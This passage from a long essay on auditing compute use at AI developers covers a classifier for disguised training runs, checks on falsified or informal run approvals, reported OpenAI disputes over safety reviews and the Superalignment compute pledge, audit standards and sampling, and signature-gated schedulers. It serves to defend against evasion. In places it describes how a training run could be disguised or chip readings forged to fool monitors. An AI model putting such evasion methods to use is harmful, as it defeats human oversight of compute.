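The real number of false flags could be much higher or lower, because the 3.06 per cent applies to 30-second windows. A 48-hour job contains 5,760 of them, so an innocent job would produce about 176 false flags on each chip. An auditor who investigated every job with at least one flagged window would investigate almost every job. Requiring a large share of a job's windows to be flagged would remove many false alarms if the errors were scattered. But some kinds of inference may resemble training throughout, and taking more readings would not correct that error.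 A company would have to measure the error rate for whole jobs on its own cluster.

The auditor can also start with the largest jobs. If only 40 of the 1,000 jobs used more than 10,000 GPU-hours, a 3.06 per cent false-positive rate would produce about one false flag among them. The auditor would first have to add up the GPU-hours of linked jobs to avoid missing a run split into smaller jobs.

### Checking code, data and checkpoints

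An auditor with access to the company's files can rule out most false positives without interviewing anyone. The table lists some checks based on how these kinds of work normally run.

| Label | What the records normally show | What would need explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | The job loads a finished model and answers requests | A new checkpoint, or far too few requests for the GPU-hours |
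| Evaluation | The job loads a model and a set of tests, and saves scores | A fine-tuned model that the team keeps training after the test |
| Safety work | The job may train a model for a stated safety purpose | General training data, or a checkpoint that ends up in a product |

Suppose 24 of the 32 flagged jobs wrote no checkpoint and served enough requests to account for their GPU-hours. Of the other eight, seven had approvals that allowed brief fine-tuning, and the teams deleted the resulting models. The auditor would start with the last job, because it saved a checkpoint every few hours and another job later continued from one of those checkpoints.

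The code would show whether the job ran a backward pass and an optimiser update, and the storage logs might show which data it read. A training run on 4.3 trillion tokens, the hypothetical team's total for a 200-billion-parameter model, would read about 17 terabytes at four bytes per token. Few inference jobs need that much prepared text, although a company might use a model to filter a dataset of that size. Without storage logging, the lack of a recorded checkpoint would be very weak evidence that the job wasn't training.

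For safety work, these records matter more than the hardware readings. An auditor can't tell from a power meter whether a run trained a safety monitor or a more capable product, because both involve the same operations. The auditor has to look at the data and at what the team did with the model, and may still have to make a judgement, because a model trained to find security flaws, for example, could help the company protect its systems and also improve its next product.

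### When the auditor works inside the company

Most of this research, like the arms-control proposals, assumes an outside regulator that doesn't trust the operator. An internal auditor can read the code and data, and so needs the measurements only to help choose which jobs to examine. False alarms are also less serious, since the auditor can often resolve one by reading a job script.

Whether the auditor can trust the chip readings depends on who is hiding the run. Rahman and Tajdari consider two kinds of evader: a cloud customer, who controls its own programs but not the machine's underlying software, and a hardware operator, who controls both. A research team is normally in the customer's position and can't alter the readings. If a cluster administrator helps the team, the team gains the operator's power to forge them. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that improving the classifier would not solve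 that problem.

Tamper-resistant hardware might eventually prevent this. Until then, the auditor could attach independent probes to a random sample of machines and compare the results with the reported readings. Rahman and Tajdari made a similar comparison on one desktop computer with a plug-in power meter. For undisguised work, each extra watt reported by the chip corresponded to about 0.97 extra watts at the wall. Some of the disguised runs used much more power at the wall than expected from the chip readings. Someone outside the cluster team would have to install the probes and collect the results.

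Employees may also be able to read the classifier's code. Rahman and Tajdari's lowest detection rates came from disguises designed with knowledge of the code, so a company should restrict access to the classifier and its thresholds. It should also save the readings from every confirmed case of mislabelled training, because the classifier caught every disguise for which it had examples.

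## Informal approvals and approvals claimed by leaders

To check a job against its approval, an auditor needs the approval in writing. If someone approved the job informally, by speech or message, the auditor has only people's memories and perhaps a few lines of chat.

Researchers ask for approval informally mainly because waiting is expensive. If each of the hypothetical team's 5,000 chips costs $2 an hour, leaving them idle for three days before a committee meeting costs 5,000 × 72 × $2 = $720,000. Runs crash at night, and chips become available at short notice when another team finishes early. A manager who gets a call asking for approval on a Saturday may well say yes and leave the form until Monday.

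A manager may give a genuine approval, but people may later disagree about what it covered. "Go ahead and try it" could mean a two-day test or the full 30-day run. If the manager meant a test, an engineer who tells the cluster staff that the full run was approved has falsified the approval if they knew this, and made a mistake if they honestly misunderstood. The chat log would look the same in both cases.

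People can remember the terms of a spoken agreement differently, as happened in OpenAI's early years. The account comes from an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Zvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of the company's founders, all confirmed that Altman had promised to resign as chief executive if the other two asked him to. According to the article, he made the promise in exchange for the job. Altman disputes that there was an exchange, and Brockman calls the promise an informal and "purely altruistic" offer.

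People can also exaggerate an approval by choosing ambiguous words. In February 2024, many OpenAI employees learned from the Wall Street Journal that Altman wanted to raise trillions of dollars for a chip venture. He insisted at an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in", according to the New Yorker passages that Zvi quotes. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, sent a message urging him not to suggest falsely that the effort had approval. Listeners could easily take "looped in" to mean that the teams had agreed to the plan, even if they had only been told about it.

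### Why a senior person's claim is hard to challenge

Management override happens when a senior person sets aside or misreports a control that binds others. ISA 240, the international auditing standard on fraud, treats it as a significant risk in every audit, because managers can get around controls that otherwise work well.

A chief executive can override the safety committee openly by telling it in writing that a run will start without its review. The committee can then object, and the rules may even allow the exception. If the chief executive instead falsely tells the engineers that the committee has already agreed, the committee doesn't know there is anything to object to.

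Suppose the invented developer's research director tells a cluster administrator that the committee has approved the team's 3.6 million GPU-hours. If a junior engineer made this claim, the administrator would ask for the ticket number. But a director often hears of decisions first, so the claim is plausible. To check it, the administrator would have to ask the committee's chair, in effect, whether the director was lying. The director may also influence the administrator's next promotion, which is one reason whistleblower protection matters here.

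A board has more power than an administrator, but it too depends on what the chief executive tells it. Helen Toner was one of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 (he returned within days). She later said that he could always produce "some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation of why it wasn't a big deal" (Fortune, 2024). In her account, the four directors concluded only after years of such explanations that they couldn't believe what he told them.

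Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was also on the board. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which records his sworn testimony from October 2025, he said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, then sent the independent directors a 52-page memo by disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear". If a board member felt he needed these precautions, a cluster administrator could hardly be expected to confront the chief executive alone.

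### OpenAI's safety reviews

The best-documented disputes over claimed approvals at an AI developer all come from OpenAI. They concern either the company's Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviews new models before release, or safety approvals for releases more generally. None is about permission to start a training run.

According to the New Yorker, Altman told OpenAI's board in late 2022 that features of GPT-4, then unreleased, had safety approval. Toner asked for the documents and found that some of the features did not have it. This check required the authority to request the documents and a reason to do so, but no special expertise.

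According to the article that Zvi quotes, Tasha McCauley, another director, learned of a different problem by chance. As she left a board meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said that people "completely ignored" the matter.

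Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, gave a similar account in testimony, according to AIChief, a secondary source. AIChief describes the model as a version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Campbell said the model itself posed no significant risk, but that she wanted the company to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful. Since Altman reportedly left the release out of his briefings, the directors had no claim to check. An auditor who only verifies the approvals in a briefing would also have missed the release.

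Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most direct account because she testified under oath about her own conversation. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), citing The Verge's report, says she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth. According to The Verge, Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, whose account differed from Altman's. She then made sure the review took place.

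Murati now runs a competing AI company, so she has an interest in the dispute. But she also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the board to justify his dismissal more fully, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). This makes it less likely that a grudge alone explains her testimony.

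Sutskever's memo has a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", which probably concerns the same episode. The section adds little independent support. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said that all the screenshots in the section came from Murati and that he had never asked Kwon about it. He didn't know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and now regarded second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

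These discrepancies came to light because Toner asked for documents, Murati asked Kwon (whose opinion Altman had cited), and an employee approached McCauley. No automatic check caught any of them. Murati's question was an informal version of direct confirmation, which auditors use routinely. It worked partly because she was senior enough to ask Kwon and to insist on the review afterwards.

### A disputed vote

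A written record can also be disputed. When OpenAI was creating its "capped-profit" company, the director Holden Karnofsky objected that the deal undervalued the non-profit. According to the New Yorker passages in Zvi's post, notes from the time record that he voted against it. A lawyer for the board warned that his dissent might prompt an investigation of the new structure. The minutes listed his vote as an abstention, apparently without his consent.

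OpenAI replied that several employees remember Karnofsky abstaining, and gave the New Yorker the minutes. The minutes can't resolve the dispute because the allegation is that they are wrong. A message Karnofsky sent at the time, or a draft of the minutes with its edit history, would be better evidence. This account is the closest of these to a falsified approval record, though it concerns the company's legal structure and OpenAI denies it.

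None of the testimony or press reports about OpenAI alleges that anyone forged an approval for a training run. This is weak evidence that it has never happened at an AI developer, since a company that discovered such a forgery would have little reason to announce it.

### OpenAI's and Altman's replies

OpenAI has answered criticism of Altman's dismissal and return by citing an independent review by the law firm WilmerHale. When it announced the result in March 2024, the company said that the dismissal arose from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety or security, and that his conduct did not require his removal. These conclusions do not establish whether any particular claim of approval was accurate.

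OpenAI did not publish the review's full findings. Altman told the New Yorker he believed all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings on them. In a passage Zvi quotes, a person with direct knowledge called that claim "an absolute, outright lie". Like a spoken approval, a review with no written report is hard to use as evidence for either side.

Altman often responded to other parts of the article by saying that he didn't remember an event or remembered it differently. Zvi quotes two examples involving Dario Amodei, who later left OpenAI to co-found its rival Anthropic. In the first, Amodei discovered that a contract let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with another company. Altman denied the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

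The second example involved a spoken claim rather than a contract. According to Amodei's notes, Altman told him and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, that a senior executive had said they were plotting a coup. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied having said anything. Altman then denied making the claim, according to a person briefed on the exchange. Altman recalls accusing them only of "political behavior". Asking the supposed source exposed a contradiction, but nobody could prove what Altman had originally said without a record of the first conversation.

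These accounts received more attention during *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, accused the company and its leaders of betraying its non-profit mission. *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (Axios, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyers cited testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The suit was about OpenAI's change of purpose, so the verdict does not show whether Altman misdescribed a safety approval.

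### The 20 per cent pledge

A developer can also announce a compute allocation and then mostly fail to deliver it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later it disbanded the team. About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment.

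The wording of the pledge makes it hard to say exactly how far OpenAI fell short. One of Kahn's sources said nobody gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20 per cent, and listed several possible readings. The table gives each year's share as a percentage of the annual compute available to OpenAI when it made the pledge. The source did not specify the split in the last row, so its figures are one possibility.

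| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

Under the first reading, OpenAI promised four times as much compute as under the other two. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the New Yorker that the team got between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's compute, according to the passages Zvi quotes. At 2 per cent, OpenAI would have been on schedule under the last reading, though the team did not last until year four.

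The pledge covered compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but the sources for the 1 to 2 per cent figure may have meant a share of its later, larger supply. If that supply had tripled, 2 per cent of it would equal 6 per cent of the original amount, which is enough to satisfy the second reading. One researcher also said that most of the team's compute was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips", so a count in GPU-hours would overstate what the team received.

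OpenAI may have meant to keep its promise, so breaking it doesn't prove that the announcement was false. But when Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him the commitment had never been realistic. If she was right, the announcement misdescribed the allocation from the start. The team's researchers believed the company was saving its better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes.

OpenAI's own records could probably have settled most of this. Purchase records and cloud contracts from July 2023 would show the total that the pledge referred to. A written allocation decision, if anyone made one, would specify the unit and the yearly schedule. The quarterly budgets would show how much compute executives granted the team. The scheduler's limits and job records would show how much the team could use, how much it did use, and on which chips.

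If the budget was 20 per cent but the scheduler's limit was 2 per cent, somebody failed to carry out the decision. If the limit was 20 per cent and the team used only 2 per cent, the team may not have needed more, though Kahn's sources describe routine refusals of "flex" compute, which would count against that explanation.

### Recording urgent approvals within a fixed time

Banning spoken approvals would probably lead staff to hide them, because staff would still be under pressure to start runs quickly. A developer could instead allow spoken approvals for urgent runs, provided that someone records each one within a fixed time. Hospitals handle urgent prescriptions similarly. A nurse writes down the doctor's spoken order, and the doctor signs it later.

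For a training run, the requester would enter the approver's name, the time of the conversation, the maximum GPU-hours, the chip type, the starting checkpoint and the reason for the hurry. The approver would confirm the entry from their own account. The system would add the time of entry automatically, so nobody could backdate the record. If the approver hadn't confirmed by the deadline, the scheduler would save a checkpoint and pause the run.

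The deadline limits how much compute someone can get with a false claim. The invented team uses 120,000 GPU-hours a day, so with a 24-hour deadline it could use 12 per cent of the committee's limit of 1 million before the scheduler stopped it. With a week's deadline it could use 840,000. The company could also cap unconfirmed runs at, say, 100,000 GPU-hours, which would last 20 hours on 5,000 chips or 80 hours on 1,250. A small experiment could then run all weekend without anyone having to find the approver.

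Exemptions need a stricter rule. The department that grants one should record it, rather than the person who benefits. Under that rule, Murati could have looked for an entry from the legal department before asking Kwon. A chief executive could still order the lawyers to make a false entry, but at least one other person would have to take part. The system could also notify the safety committee and a board member whenever an executive waives a review.

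Auditors should also count how often people use the urgent route. A few such approvals a month would be normal at a company where runs crash and chips become free unexpectedly. If one manager grants most of them, or if a team's largest runs are always urgent, auditors should ask what made the runs urgent and why the team couldn't have planned for them.

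## How auditors test whether an approval is genuine

An approval ticket can show a name, a time and a number of GPU-hours even if the named person never made the decision. The closest professional rules for checking such records come from financial auditing, which has long had to consider forged payment approvals. Auditors of compute approvals don't have to follow these rules, but they can borrow from them.

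Under the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's revised standard on fraud, an auditor judging whether a document is authentic may consider whether the stated source produced it, whether that source had the authority to do so, and whether anyone has improperly altered it (*International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)*, reproduced in full by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, 2025). For a run approval, the auditor also has to check that the decision came before the run and covers what ran.

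Suppose the invented developer's safety committee approved 1.2 million GPU-hours on 29 May under approval number 1240, enough to run 5,000 chips for ten days. The team started its run at 09:00 on 1 June. On 10 June someone changed the approved figure to 3.6 million, and the run used exactly that amount. The auditor doesn't yet know about the change.

### When an auditor may accept a document

The older version of ISA 240 included a sentence that let auditors accept records and documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. The IAASB deleted that sentence from the revised version, which applies to audits of accounts for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. For companies whose financial year is the calendar year, it will first apply to their 2027 accounts.

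Accounting firms and regulators disagreed about the deletion, according to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025). Firms worried that readers would think it gave auditors a wider duty to check documents. Regulators wanted the IAASB to also remove the same idea from ISA 200, the standard on an auditor's overall objectives. The IAASB kept the deletion but did not require auditors to search for forgeries. Auditors must investigate further if something leads them to believe that a document is not authentic, or that someone has changed its terms without telling them.

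US rules are similar. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under *AS 1105*, auditors need not be experts in authenticating documents, but they should change or add to their planned checks if a document may be false. *AS 2401*, the PCAOB's standard on fraud, gives the example of an employee who hides a theft by falsifying electronic approvals for payments, and acknowledges that audits rarely involve authenticating such documents.

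ISA 240 (Revised) lists possible reasons to doubt a document, and several would apply to compute approvals. A ticket number may be out of sequence or appear twice. A form may lack information that similar forms contain, or someone other than the usual person may have signed it. An electronic document may show a last edit after the date it was supposedly final. Approval 1240 has this last problem, so an auditor who saw the edit date would have to investigate, but one who saw only a printout might not notice anything wrong.

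The IAASB (2026) is consulting on a revision of ISA 500, the standard on audit evidence. The current standard requires auditors to consider whether the information they use is reliable. The revision would instead require them to evaluate its reliability, according to *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from the AUASB, Australia's standard-setter. Authenticity would be one of five attributes of reliability, along with accuracy, completeness, absence of bias and credibility.

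The proposals would also remove ISA 200's wording about accepting documents as genuine, though auditors still wouldn't have to consider whether every document is authentic. In its work plan, the IAASB (2026) aims to finish the revision in the last quarter of 2027. It would take effect about 18 months after approval, so probably not before 2029.

Under the standards, auditors decide when they need a specialist. ISA 240 (Revised) lists several possible ways to follow up a doubtful document, including questioning staff, asking a third party directly, using software that checks the document's integrity and having an expert evaluate it. For a compute approval, the auditor would need a specialist if the answer depended on something an ordinary user can't see, such as whether someone had changed a date directly in the ticket system's database. A database engineer with no connection to the team could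 compare the current entry with old backups.

### Did the approver have authority?

The auditor checks the approver and the amount against the company rules in force on the day of the decision. To do this, the auditor needs the written list of who may approve what, its earlier versions, and personnel records that show who held each post at the time. At the invented developer, a manager's approval of 3.6 million GPU-hours is invalid even if the manager really gave it, because only the committee can approve more than 1 million. For approval 1240, the auditor would also check the minutes to see whether the committee met on 29 May with enough members to make a decision.

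An unexpected name may have an innocent explanation, such as a deputy covering for someone on holiday or a reorganisation that gave the same job a new title. The auditor should ask for a written delegation that predates the approval. A delegation written afterwards may have been an attempt to tidy up the records, but it is weak evidence that the deputy had authority at the time.

The auditor should also check who requested the compute. A research manager who approves her own team's run may be within her approval limit and break no rule, but nobody independent has reviewed the request.

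### Did the named person really approve it?

The most useful test is direct confirmation, which means asking the named approver through a channel the requester doesn't control, as Mira Murati did informally at OpenAI. A company auditor would take the approver's contact details from the staff directory, not the ticket, and get the answer directly from the approver.

The wording of an auditor's question affects whether it can expose a false approval. If the auditor asks the committee's chair whether she approved number 1240, she may open the ticket, recognise the project and say yes. If the auditor asks what the committee approved for the team at the end of May, she has to rely on her memory or her own notes. If she answers "ten days" and the ticket says something different, the auditor knows something is wrong with the ticket.

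Auditors can miss a fraud if they don't ask the source directly, as the collapse of the German payments company Wirecard in June 2020 showed. Wirecard had claimed to hold €1.9 billion at two banks in the Philippines, but both banks said the documents supporting this were false. The Financial Times reported that month that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had for three years failed to ask a Singapore bank directly about up to €1 billion that Wirecard claimed to hold there. EY had instead relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from a trustee who supposedly managed the money. EY blamed an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world.

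An auditor at an AI developer would be relying on an intermediary, as EY relied on the trustee, if they let a project manager check with the chair and report back, or if they accepted the requester's screenshot of the chair's message. If the requester may have had access to the chair's account, the auditor should phone the chair or meet her in person, because the requester could write the reply to an email.

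Direct confirmation can also fail if the approver is colluding with the team. In AS 2401, the PCAOB warns that an auditor may receive a false confirmation from a third party who is colluding with management. An approver at an AI developer is less independent than an outside party such as a bank, since the approver and the requester usually work for the same company. Under AS 1105, asking a company's staff is not enough alone to show that a control worked, so the auditor should also check the minutes, the approver's calendar and the login records.

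An approver's denial that they made the decision doesn't prove forgery. A busy approver may have forgotten a two-line message from four months ago, or an assistant may have entered the decision with the approver's permission. The approver may also have a reason to deny it if the run later caused trouble.

### Did the approval come before the run?

The auditor compares the time of the decision with the time someone submitted the run's first job. Both times should come from server records, because anyone can type "29 May" into a form on 3 June. If a run has several linked jobs, the auditor has to use the earliest one.

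Other details can reveal a backdated approval. Suppose ticket 1262 is dated 29 May, but staff opened tickets 1261 and 1263 on 3 June. Unless someone reserved the number earlier, the date is probably wrong. An approval dated 29 May would also need explaining if it named a group of chips that the company didn't install until 12 June.

File metadata, the information that a computer stores about a file, can help too, but people often read too much into it.

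| Metadata | What it suggests | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Last edited after the approval's stated date | Someone saved the file later | The person only changed its format or corrected a typing error |
| Created after the stated date | This copy is more recent than the decision | Someone downloaded or copied an older file |
| Created and last edited before the run | The approval may be on time | Someone set the computer's clock back or changed the dates |
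| Author is not the approver | Another person may have written the file | An assistant or an old template supplied the name |

A late last-saved date is usually more informative than an early one, because an honest approver has little reason to make a document look newer than it is. But a late date shows only that someone saved the file, not what they changed. An early date proves little if the file has always been on the requester's own computer. If the requester emailed the file on 29 May, the mail server's copy is much better evidence, as long as the requester doesn't control the server.

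Time zones can also make a genuine approval look suspicious. Many servers record times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and 01:30 on 1 June in UTC is 18:30 on 31 May in San Francisco. Late paperwork can have the same effect. A spoken approval that is written up later is honestly recorded as long as the record gives the dates of both the decision and the entry.

The original decision in approval 1240 passes this test because the committee made it three days before the run. The change on 10 June could also be a genuine extension. At 120,000 GPU-hours a day, the team would have reached 1.2 million at 09:00 on 11 June, so an extension on 10 June would still have come before the extra work.

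### Does the approval cover what ran?

The auditor compares the approval's terms with the scheduler's records field by field, as with approval 1182. This works best when done both from the approval to the records and from the records to the approval, because each direction can reveal different problems.

For each approval, the auditor finds every job that used it and adds up the GPU-hours. This reveals runs that exceeded what someone approved, as well as unused approvals, which the company should cancel before someone attaches one to a different run. The auditor also looks for an approval ticket for each job in the scheduler, which reveals runs that nobody approved.

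Financial auditors also check in both directions. The PCAOB's AS 1105 distinguishes "occurrence", meaning that recorded transactions happened, from "completeness", meaning that the accounts include every transaction they should.

The table shows five invented cases.

| Case | GPU-hours approved | GPU-hours used | From approvals to runs | From runs to approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 800,000 | 780,000 | Match | Match |
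| Overrun | 500,000 | 900,000 | 400,000 too many | Each job may match by itself |
| Unapproved run | None | 600,000 | No ticket to start from | No ticket found |
| Unused approval | 700,000 | None | No run found | No job to start from |
| Approval 1240 | 3.6 million on the altered ticket | 3.6 million | Match | Match |

A mismatch may be innocent. The run may have restarted after a hardware failure, or the committee may have approved an extension in a separate ticket. An engineer may also have typed 1128 instead of 1182 in the approval field, which would make one run look unapproved and the limit approved for another look exceeded.

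Auditors can match approvals to runs, and runs to approvals, only if they have complete lists of both. Under AS 1105, auditors should test the accuracy and completeness of information a company produces, or test the controls over it. The auditor of compute approvals should therefore export the tickets and job records directly rather than accept a spreadsheet from the research team, and should ask about any missing ticket numbers. If a run never appeared in any scheduler, the auditor needs the company-wide compute accounts to find it.

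### Is the record unaltered?

The auditor can detect the change to approval 1240 by comparing the ticket with a copy that the editor couldn't alter. Many ticket systems email each decision to the people involved, so the committee members' inboxes may still contain the original figure of 1.2 million. The ticket's edit history, the committee's minutes and a backup from before 10 June could also show that figure. A digital signature on the original ticket could expose the change without a second copy.

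Under AS 1105, original documents are generally more reliable than photocopies or digitised versions, and evidence that an auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. If the requester sent the auditor a PDF of the ticket, it would be weak evidence on both counts. The auditor could instead export the ticket and its history from the system.

The PCAOB requires similar care with electronic information that a company received from outside. An auditor should find out how the company received and stored it, and either test whether the company changed it or test the controls that protect it. If a cloud provider emails an invoice to the company and a manager forwards it to the auditor, the auditor could ask the provider for another copy.

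An altered ticket may still accurately record what the committee decided. The committee may have met again on 10 June and extended the run to 30 days, and a clerk may have updated the old ticket instead of opening a new one. In that case, the minutes should record the second decision and the members should remember it. Moving to new ticket software can also give thousands of old tickets the same last-edited time, which the auditor would see by listing them together.

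### How many approvals to test

A program can check authority, timing and scope for every approval. AS 1105 gives this kind of automated check as an example of when auditors might test every item. Contacting approvers and comparing old copies take much longer. If checking each approval this way took half an hour, the invented developer's 2,000 approvals a month would take 1,000 hours, so the auditor has to choose a sample.

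The chance of finding at least one false approval is

1 − (1 − p)^n,

where p is the chance that a single draw selects a false approval and n is the number of draws. The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every false approval in the sample.

Suppose that four of the 2,000 approvals are false and that each is for 900,000 GPU-hours. They are only 0.2 per cent of the approvals. If the 2,000 approvals together cover all 72 million GPU-hours in the month, the false ones cover 5 per cent of the compute. With 59 draws, the chances are:

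- 1 − 0.998^59 ≈ 11 per cent if every approval is equally likely to be drawn.
- 1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95 per cent if the auditor weights the draws by compute.

To weight the sample by GPU-hours, the auditor lists the approvals and numbers their GPU-hours consecutively from 1 to 72 million. A computer picks a random number in that range, and the auditor tests the approval whose GPU-hours include that number. An approval for 900,000 GPU-hours is 100 times as likely to be chosen as one for 9,000. Financial auditors use the same method with units of money.

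Without the weighting, the auditor would have to test 1,054 different approvals to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. Weighting also prevents a team from avoiding detection by splitting its requests. If the team replaced the four false approvals with 400 for 9,000 GPU-hours each, the false approvals would still cover 5 per cent of the compute, and each draw would be just as likely to select one.

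When auditors weight their sample of runs by compute, they should take the GPU-hours from the scheduler where possible. A ticket for 9,000 GPU-hours may belong to a run that used 900,000, and an auditor who relied on the ticket would give that run far too little weight. Sampling from the scheduler's records can also select a run that has no ticket.

Auditors won't recognise every false compute approval they examine. There seems to be no published measurement of how often they would, but a company could estimate it by planting some and counting how many its auditors recognise. If auditors recognise a share d of the false approvals they examine, the chance of finding at least one becomes 1 − (1 − pd)^n. At d = 50 per cent, that chance falls to 6 per cent with unweighted draws and 78 per cent with weighted draws.

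A clean sample doesn't prove that every approval is genuine. Even if the auditor recognised every forgery, 59 clean draws would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only false approvals covering at least about 5 per cent of the compute, or 3.6 million GPU-hours. To rule out a false approval for 1 million GPU-hours, the committee's limit, the auditor would need about 215 clean draws.

The auditor could also test every large approval. At most 90 approvals can be for 800,000 GPU-hours or more, because 90 of that size would account for all 72 million GPU-hours. AS 1105 allows auditors to select all items above a certain amount, but they can't use the results to estimate how many of the remaining items are false. They would need a separate random sample of the remaining items for that.

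Whatever the method, research teams should not be able to predict how auditors will test their approvals. Under ISA 240 (Revised), auditors must include some unpredictability in what they check, when they check it and how thoroughly. If a team knows that the auditor examines only approvals above 800,000 GPU-hours, it can avoid scrutiny by requesting 790,000.

### From a suspicious record to a finding

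Suppose the auditor draws approval 1240 and the chair remembers approving only ten days. Before telling anyone on the research team, the auditor should save the evidence, including the ticket and its edit history, the committee's emails and minutes, the scheduler's records and the logins from 10 June. The login records are the most urgent because the company may soon delete them. An administrator with no connection to the team should make the copies, and the auditor should store a hash of each file and note who copied it and when.

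The auditor should then interview people separately, starting with the committee members and finishing with the person whose user account changed the ticket, so that the auditor knows enough by then to check that person's answers. It is better to ask what happened before showing anyone the documents, because people may adjust their answers to fit them. ISA 240 (Revised) requires auditors to investigate inconsistent answers. Consistent answers may also be false, because several people can agree on the same misleading story, as the PCAOB warns in AS 2401.

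Suppose the change was made from the user account of Ortiz, the engineer, who says the chair agreed by phone on 10 June to the longer run. The auditor should look for evidence that would exist if this were true and that Ortiz couldn't have created. For example, the chair might have written a note about the extension or told another committee member. A phone record would show that the two spoke, but not what the chair agreed to.

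The auditor also has to consider whether Ortiz made an honest mistake. Perhaps the chair said "fine, but send it to the committee", and Ortiz heard only the first word. A mistake is more plausible if Ortiz explained the change in the ticket and told colleagues about it, and less plausible if Ortiz deleted the notification emails, used someone else's account, or made similar changes to other tickets. The date of the change doesn't settle the question, because an honest engineer would also ask for more time shortly before the run reached its limit.

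Under both international and US standards, financial auditors do not decide whether someone has committed fraud in the legal sense. The auditor of approval 1240 could likewise report that the committee approved 1.2 million GPU-hours, that someone using Ortiz's account changed the figure, and that there is no evidence of a later decision. The report should state separately how strong the evidence of intent is. If the login records have expired and the chair and Ortiz still disagree, the auditor may have to leave intent unresolved.

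The auditor should then look for other records with the same weakness. If Ortiz could edit a committee decision, other engineers probably could too, and any earlier test that relied on those tickets may need repeating. ISA 240 (Revised) requires auditors who find a misstatement due to fraud to check for control weaknesses and reconsider the reliability of evidence already collected.

If Ortiz says the research director ordered the change, the auditor should not leave the investigation to the director. Under ISA 240 (Revised), auditors must normally report suspected fraud involving management to the people who oversee the company, such as its board. The IAASB also ordinarily considers even a small fraud by senior management significant, because it casts doubt on the integrity of the people responsible for the company's controls. By the same reasoning, a director's false approval of 50,000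 GPU-hours could be more serious than an engineer's accidental overrun of a million.

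## Approval systems that resist forgery and later alteration

The auditor of approval 1240 discovers the altered figure after the run has used 3.6 million GPU-hours. A company could instead design its approval system to stop the run at the 1.2 million GPU-hours the committee agreed to, and to keep evidence of any later edit to the record. No AI developer seems to have published a description of such a system for training runs, but most of the parts exist in systems that protect software and websites.

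### Google's check on new software

Google has a similar problem with its engineers, because one of them could write a program that reads users' data and run it without telling anyone. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, explains how the company tries to prevent this. (Borg is the system that schedules jobs on Google's clusters.)

At least one engineer other than the author must approve most changes to the source code. A locked-down build system then turns the code into a program and signs a certificate that identifies the source and the program's hash. When someone submits the program as a job, Borg checks it against a written policy. By default, the job starts only if its code and settings went through the required process, even if the person submitting it has permission to run jobs. A job that passes also receives the cryptographic credentials it needs to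 get data from other services. Policy changes also require review, so an engineer can't loosen the rules alone before submitting a job.

Google says that human review before deployment doesn't suit the iterative development of machine-learning code, so it makes an exception and uses other controls instead. An AI developer that required signatures for every experiment would probably have the same difficulty. But a run approval concerns the size and purpose of a run more than each line of its code, so a company could require signatures for large runs and give teams a monthly compute allowance for small ones.

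### A run that needs signatures to start

For a large training run, the system could work as follows:

1. The team submits a request that fixes the code, dataset, starting checkpoint, type of chip, maximum GPU-hours and expiry date.
2. Software computes a hash of the request, m = H(request). Changing even one digit of the request produces a different m.
3. Each approver reads the request and signs m with a private key stored on a hardware device.
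4. The scheduler recomputes the hash, checks the signatures against a list of the committee's public keys, and starts the job only if everything matches.
5. The scheduler subtracts the GPU-hours used from the limit. When none are left, it saves a checkpoint and stops the job.
6. The scheduler writes the approval, each job and its actual use to a tamper-evident log.

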